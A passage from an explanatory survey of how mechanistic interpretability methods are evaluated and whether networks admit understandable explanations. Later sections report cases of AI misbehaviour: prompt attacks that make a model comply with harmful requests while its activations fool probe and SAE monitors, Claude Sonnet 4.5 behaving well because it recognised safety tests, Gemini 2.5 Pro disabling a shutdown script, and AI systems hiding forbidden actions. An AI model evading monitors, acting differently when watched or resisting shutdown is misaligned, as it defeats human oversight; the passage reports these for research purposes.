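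Researchers can check a verbaliser by giving the original text to an ordinary language model and asking it the same questions. If the ordinary model does equally well, the verbaliser's accuracy is no evidence about the internal states of the model being studied. Questions about something the text doesn't reveal, such as a habit the studied model acquired in training, are a better test. Researchers can also alter the activation to fit a different description and see whether the studied model's behaviour changes accordingly.

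### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any explanation that a method produces for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Networks with random weights are the obvious place to look for such explanations, and Sutter and colleagues' perfect alignments with untrained Pythia models are one example.

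In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector for every token, which destroyed the link between a word and its representation. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and graded labels for 100 entries from each SAE.

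In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still gives the word "mango" a consistent representation, so an SAE can find an entry for "mango" that is easy to label. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each entry, they found a difference that the label scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't rule out that SAEs do.

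Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.04 if three of them match the trained one and 0.01 if none do.

They first tried this on probes for the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. They also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's states for the place names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the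 trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. A probe can learn much about a review from words such as "awful", and random layers preserve information about which words are present, so the test measures how much the trained layers add. Such comparisons are easy to run, since a researcher can often keep most of the trained model and randomise only one block of layers. But they set a low standard, because an explanation can fit the trained network better than it fits any random one and still be wrong.

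### Random directions and random circuits

Researchers can also randomise the explanation and leave the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAEs' weights fixed at or kept near random values. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and couldn't change. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each dictionary entry were fixed at random values.

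These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained SAEs on every standard measure. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single entries correspond to known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge. They reconstructed 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for fully trained SAEs.

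The result counts against the measures more than against SAEs, because the restricted SAEs were not wholly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream. An SAE with fixed random directions can also still learn when each entry should be active, and a label only has to describe when an entry is active.

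Researchers usually compare a circuit with random sets of the same number of parts. For example, they might measure the faithfulness of the 26 heads and of 99 random sets of 26 heads, then use the formula above. In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues added formal hypothesis tests to the usual circuit criteria, and Méloux and colleagues regard these tests as the closest existing example of what they recommend.

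A random circuit is a weak baseline. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a random set of 26 usually contains at most one of the three name movers, and almost any sensible circuit will do better. A circuit for a different task is a stronger baseline. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs did barely better than the circuits for other tasks. Many published circuits might outperform random circuits but not circuits for other tasks.

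### Tests with known answers

None of these comparisons can show that an explanation is correct, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained language model. Researchers therefore also make test cases for which they know the correct explanation.

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the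 others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. Real activations may have more structure than random directions do, which could make the task easier or harder.

The same approach works for algorithms. Using networks with built-in formulas, Sutter and colleagues showed that a non-linear map could score almost perfectly with the wrong formula, which no test on an ordinary model could have established. The main drawback is that these networks are designed to have a clean solution, and a method that finds it may fail on a large model with redundant parts.

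Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They trained one model to perform the indirect object task with a circuit they had chosen. On this model, they score a method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. The benchmark's other models, whose true circuits are unknown, are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

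For these ordinary models, the benchmark normalises faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the margin between the right answer for the original prompt and the right answer for an altered one, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. Their two scores are CPR, the area under the curve, and CMD, the area between the curve and the line f = 1.

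CPR is higher for circuits that perform well, while CMD is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. Suppose the full model's margin is 4, the ablated model's is 0, and a circuit without the negative name movers has a margin of 4.8. Then f is 1.2, which improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CMD is the better score for someone who wants to explain the model's whole algorithm.

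The best circuits came from methods that estimate each connection's effect, often from gradients, and from methods that learn which connections to keep. A second part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a variable in a model's state. Distributed alignment search did best there, while SAE entries did no better than the state's ordinary coordinates.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. Combining several circuit methods helped, as did filtering out parts with unstable effects. Methods that used non-linear functions were substantially better at locating variables. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes this last result hard to interpret, because the non-linear methods may have computed part of the answer themselves. The benchmark's private test set partly guards against this, since its indirect object sentences use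 names and objects absent from the public data, but a high score doesn't rule it out.

### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues' proofs for networks that combine shuffles are the strictest test so far, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. Suppose the idealised network gives the correct answer a margin of 2 on one input and 1 on another, and the real network's scores could shift either margin by up to 1.5. The proof guarantees a correct answer only on the first input, although the real network may be right on both.

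The method has been limited to small networks partly because worst-case errors can grow at every layer. If each of 12 layers could double an error, an initial error of 0.001 would become 4.1, more than GPT-2 small's average margin on the mango task. The proof would then guarantee nothing about a typical sentence, even if the errors mostly cancelled out in practice.

The task also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Multiplying shuffles has one, and involves only 14,400 pairs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and for most of them nobody could specify the correct next word. A researcher could restrict the proof to a narrow set, such as the mango sentences, but the guarantee would hold only within that set.

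### Explanations that fail on new data

All the other tests use a sample of inputs. If an explanation correctly predicts all of 300 randomly chosen cases, a researcher can be about 95% confident that it fails on no more than 1% of cases of that kind, but she has learned much less about other kinds. The three-step procedure for the mango task, for example, fails when both names occur twice.

Joshi and colleagues list similar failures: edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes and steering vectors that are unreliable on unfamiliar text. They argue that one can predict such failures by asking what varied in the original data. If every positive review in a sample is about a film and every negative one is about food, tests on that sample can't distinguish a direction for sentiment from a direction for topic. Distinguishing them requires other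 examples, such as positive reviews of food.

A few well-chosen reviews would help here, though more data of the same kind wouldn't. But researchers have to guess which properties might be confused. They can separate topic from sentiment because they have words for both, but a model may rely on a distinction that nobody has thought to test.

### Which claims need which evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three types distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence for one type of claim doesn't justify a claim of the next type. In their example of a model that refuses harmful requests, activations that predict refusal show only an association. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on average over some prompts, that is evidence for a claim about intervention. A counterfactual claim is about a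 single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a request it obeyed.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to show that the change affected only refusal.

Of 186 claims examined in 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends heavily on how one reads words such as "encodes", so it isn't a count of false claims.

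Economists usually state the assumptions under which their data would identify a cause. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers should do the same. In their view, researchers often report a good test score instead of the assumptions that would connect it to the claim. The table combines their examples with those of Joshi and colleagues.

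| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a property | The state contains the information | Whether later layers use it |
| A label predicts activations | When the feature is active | What the feature does to the output |
| Steering a dictionary entry changes behaviour | The entry can affect the output | Whether the model divides its activations the same way |
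| Ablating a circuit harms performance | The circuit matters on these prompts | Whether other pathways also matter |
| Swaps have the predicted effect | The alignment works on these inputs | Whether the search found a spurious alignment |

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Eight relied fully or partly on a test score instead. The two that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers. None of the papers had such a section, and between 19 and 26 relied on a test score, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements are resolved.

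Neither audit can establish how common the problem is in the field. In the larger one, the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't contain a dedicated section, so they were almost certain to find none. They also agreed on only 57% of the papers when rating how fully the assumptions were disclosed. The smaller audit covered the main text, but it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

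The recommendation is still sensible. For the mango circuit, it would require Wang and colleagues to state that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the margin is a good measure of the behaviour. They would also have to test at least one of these assumptions and explain what follows if it fails. Their completeness test had already cast doubt on the first assumption.

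### Five dimensions of evaluation

In November 2026 Barez and colleagues proposed that researchers evaluate every method in five ways and report all the results, including the unfavourable ones:

| Dimension | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | How well a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
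| Stability | How far the findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict the model or repair its errors |

"Completeness" has a looser meaning here than in Wang and colleagues' work, because it doesn't require the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For causal validity, the proposal gives three scores for a set of parts S:

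necessity = 1 − (performance without S / full performance)

sufficiency = performance with only S / full performance

specificity = effect of S on the target behaviour / total effect of S on the target and control behaviours

A component can have a low necessity score and still be important. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 5%, so their necessity is 0.05, although they do most of the copying in an ordinary run. The specificity score depends on the choice of controls. If removing S has an effect of 3 on the target behaviour and 1 on each of three control behaviours, its specificity is 0.5. With six such controls it would be 0.33, although S is the same.

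Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds have little theoretical basis, that results may depend on the task, and that running all the tests is expensive, especially those with people. The proposal would still improve on current practice, in which researchers can report whichever measure suits their method.

None of the five dimensions measures whether an explanation is the only one that fits. Two researchers could assign different algorithms to the same 26 heads and report identical scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, since these depend only on which heads are in the set. A stable result doesn't rule out a rival explanation either, because a method can arrive at the same wrong explanation every time. The scores are also averages over prompts chosen to represent the behaviour. Paraphrasing those prompts tests whether the explanation still holds when the wording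 changes, but not whether it holds for kinds of input that the original prompts left out.

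## Whether there is an explanation that people can understand

All these methods and tests assume that a network's computation has a description short and clear enough for a person to follow. If it has none, better probes, dictionaries and alignment maps will only produce longer descriptions. Few researchers have defended this assumption at length, and two leading research groups have recently stopped basing their plans on it.

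### The Explanatory View Hypothesis

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis and contrast it with treating a network as an oracle, whose predictions people believe only because it has been right before.

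Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from generalisation. A network can do well on inputs outside its training data only if it has learned regularities in that data, and regularities make data compressible. A record of a swinging pendulum might contain a million positions, but one equation and the starting conditions reproduce them all. A network that predicts new swings accurately should therefore contain something that plays the role of the equation. They call the ideal version of this the ur-explanation, which accounts for the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned.

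They then define faithfulness more strictly than Wang and colleagues did. Let xᵢ be the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ the activations that an explanation predicts there. The explanation is faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer, so an algorithm that only gave the right name for the mango sentence would not qualify.

However, an exact copy of the network would score perfectly, because sᵢ would equal xᵢ everywhere. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a short explanation from a printout of the forward pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do want explanations to compress, but they note that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They don't say how much accuracy an explanation may give up to be shorter.

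### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, which means that it explains why the network gives the probabilities it does. It doesn't have to explain the larger software system around the network, which may sample text, use tools or combine several models.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives causes in the right order, but there is no aether.
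- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod grew longer because metals expand when heated" cites a law. "Its atoms vibrated harder and moved further apart" describes a mechanism.
- It is falsifiable, which means that some possible result would count against it. The three-step procedure for the mango sentence qualifies, because it implies that GPT-2 small can't choose when both names occur twice, and the model usually could.

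The definition also excludes correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

Applied strictly, these conditions would exclude much of the field's work. The attribution graphs that freeze attention have a gap at every attention head, and Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on MLPs that their account leaves out. The ontic condition is even harder to meet. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn mostly different entries, so it is hard to be confident that any particular entry is a real part of the network.

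The restriction to models also limits what an explanation can cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a full account of one network may explain little about a system in which several AI agents interact, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

### The argument from success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to show that features are real. Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. For example, satellite navigation relies on relativity, so its accuracy is a reason to think that relativity is at least roughly right.

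They use the argument twice. First, networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to anything in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer and survives interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

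The usual objection to Putnam is that false theories can succeed too. Nineteenth-century physicists made accurate new predictions about light while believing that it travelled through the aether. Interpretability has a similar problem, because a match between an algorithm and a network is surprising only if the method would not have found one anyway. Sutter and colleagues used maps flexible enough to match an algorithm to untrained networks almost perfectly. Those matches failed on unfamiliar names, so Putnam's argument is stronger when an explanation succeeds on new kinds of input.

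Even then, the explanation may not be unique. Several explanations of the small XOR networks passed every test but were incompatible with each other, so passing the tests can't be a reason to believe all of them.

The argument also falls short of what the field needs, because it supports the claim that there is something real to find but not that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics.

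A complete explanation of a model that knows the capitals of all 50 US states has to include the 50 pairs of state and capital. No rule makes that list much shorter, because the choice of capital is largely an accident of history. "The model looks up the capital" is short, but it leaves out the pairs. A large model has memorised a vast number of such facts, so an explanation of the whole model can't be both complete and short. There may still be short explanations of how it looks facts up.

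### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understandability as a separate conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, provided its explanations do not belong to a more complex class than people can handle. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not come to understand through any translation or teaching.

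They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without at least the weak form of the principle, but they don't argue that the principle is true. They invite others to formalise and test it. Nobody has yet defined the classes of complexity it refers to.

They do suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps people with notes and good tools can understand any intelligence of a comparable kind. But simulating something is easier than understanding it. Given enough time, a person could work through a forward pass with pencil and paper without learning why the model chose "Juana".

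The meaning of "most" in the weak form is also unclear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention variance explained as one possible measure. By that measure, the directions that the Jacobian lens finds would be minor, even though they strongly influence what a model can report.

### Choosing a level of explanation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that researchers too often treat how to divide a network into parts as a purely empirical question. They think unexamined assumptions about what makes an explanation good, and about the right level of analysis, can guide the experiments. They agree that the field seeks mechanisms, meaning parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon, but they reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition.

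Williams and colleagues take their model from biology, where one scientist treats the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step in a larger mechanism, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more mechanistic or more real than the other. They therefore recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, a position known as explanatory pluralism.

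Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They also say that no method is free of theory, not even training a sparse autoencoder. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

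These views can coexist with a single ur-explanation if the many useful explanations describe one computation at different levels. Pluralism is less helpful when explanations at the same level conflict. For example, "the state marks the repeated name" and "the state marks the order of the names" predict different results for the same swap, and at most one prediction can be right, whatever purpose the explanation serves.

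Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature", which can refer to the vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction, or to the content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This distinction clarifies the worry about alien concepts, which is about content. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a complicated vehicle, a twisting curve in six dimensions, but its content is a number that anyone can understand.

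### One behaviour, many routes

Some critics reject what they call the causal-mechanistic paradigm, the belief that researchers can split an AI system into smaller causal parts and build precise explanations of its behaviour from those parts. The critics rely on two experiments in which networks produced the same behaviour in many different ways.

In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that look for signs of harmful output in a model's activations. The monitors included probes, sparse autoencoders and detectors of unusual states. The researchers searched for additions to the prompt that would make the model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. The attacks worked more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. The researchers retrained a monitor on all the earlier attacks and then defeated it with a new one more than 70 times.

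In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers from Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, while it recalled facts. The rest of the network typically restored about 70% of the original output. The model was trained without dropout, which weakens Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The attacks are good evidence against the simple semantic claim that harmful intent has one recognisable signature inside a model, but weaker evidence against mechanistic explanation in general. Each disguised run still had causes that a researcher could trace, and the attackers had to search for states that ordinary prompts may never produce. Compensation doesn't rule out mechanistic explanation either. Gong and colleagues found backup heads by removing the main ones first, so researchers can sometimes include the backup routes in an explanation. But each new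 route makes the explanation longer, which matters if a person is meant to understand it.

### Arithmetic without an algorithm

The best-known evidence that a behaviour may have no tidy algorithm comes from arithmetic, where one might most expect such an algorithm. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit that Llama 3 8B uses for simple sums, and then examined its individual neurons. A small set of neurons accounted for most of the model's ability to do the sums, and each followed a narrow rule that linked a pattern in the numbers to a set of possible answers. For 36 + 59, one neuron could make answers between 90 and 100 more likely, and another could do the same for answers that end in 5. Neither rule is enough to give the answer, but 95 is the only number that satisfies both.

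When the researchers disabled the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem, accuracy fell more than when they disabled the same number of other arithmetic neurons. They concluded that the model uses an unordered set of rules, which they called a bag of heuristics, rather than a general procedure or memorized answers. They found similar results in other models.

Later studies partly support this. Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds by combining partial clues. But several studies found more order than the word "bag" suggests. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, grouped by period. A neuron in the period-10 group looks like a heuristic about last digits when studied alone, but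 the groups together compute one sum in several cyclic codes, all of which a single formula describes.

So at least part of the apparent bag of heuristics had a short description that nobody had found at first. The heuristics haven't disappeared, though, since the model probably uses more than the cyclic codes. Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because researchers know the exact function that the model should compute. They have no such formula for deciding whether a request is harmful, and a set of partial rules for that task might have no simpler summary.

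### Why two research groups changed their aims

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a problem that matters for the safety of powerful AI, finding a measurable task on current models that stands in for that problem, and trying the simplest methods first.

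Nanda and colleagues' main example is a set of safety tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model could tell that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without an algorithmic explanation of how the model recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a direction could also contain concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it could itself cause the bad behaviour, but they doubt that this happened here.

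In another of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. Without examining the model's internals, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues think that near-complete reverse engineering remains far out of reach. Their reasons include the familiar problems of superposition, the errors of sparse autoencoders, models' compensation for damage, and the cost of models designed to be interpretable. They add that models increasingly act over many steps and use tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained much more complicated.

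The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted how it had measured progress. It could reduce the reconstruction error but couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered. It had also predicted that probes built on dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, and that prediction was mostly wrong.

These are reasons to doubt present methods, but Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment. Their main claim is that an additional researcher will probably do more good by working on a concrete safety problem, and that reverse engineering should be one bet among several. Someone could accept this and still believe that a complete explanation exists. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had made a more pessimistic forecast in September 2025, when he told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious vision of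 mechanistic interpretability was probably dead.

They come closest to a claim about networks themselves in a footnote. They suspect that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded by studying the legible part. If they are right, the weak form of explanatory optimism could hold while the strong form fails. They add that their change of direction doesn't depend on this being true.

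Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

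One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

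These reasons concern urgency, and none of them implies that full explanation is impossible. They also complicate DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain its behaviour in 2025, but this will work less well on models that don't write out their reasoning. That strengthens the case for studying models' internals, though not necessarily for explaining them fully.

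### The case for the ambitious aim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers might understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. The pragmatists accept the same deadline but draw a different conclusion from it. Nanda and colleagues give extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five years, which favours work that produces results quickly.

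The strongest objection to their approach is that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one reader asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had been required to predict the practical effects of their theories first, and to consider only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but reply that too many already do, and that the hard part is knowing which difficult idea deserves years of work.

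*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint about incentives. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and under the pragmatic approach they have to compete with methods that take fewer resources and ignore the model's internals. Researchers then keep the work that scores well, which may not be the work that produces understanding. This is a real risk, but reconstruction error was also a score, and researchers spent a year trying to reduce it without learning whether their dictionaries were right. Tasks can also test understanding directly, for example when researchers have to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model.

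Others think the obstacles are partly conceptual. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network is, and that confusion comes mainly from questions that look like details, such as where one circuit ends and another begins. If so, researchers may fail to explain networks more because their concepts are poor than because the networks are messy, and a programme that measures only short-term results is unlikely to fix this.

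The most optimistic evidence comes from recent work on neurons. Cammarata, who wants large numbers of AI agents to run experiments directly on a network's neurons and circuits, says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, one of DeepMind's main reasons for pessimism becomes much weaker.

Such detail can also be useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They looked at individual neurons, among other evidence, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this.

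But a person could understand each neuron without understanding the network. In the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai counted about 286,000 important neurons per token. Someone who read one description every five seconds would need about 400 hours to read the descriptions for a single token. Cammarata's programme therefore still needs a way to summarise what large groups of neurons do together, as Feucht and colleagues did for 28 neurons.
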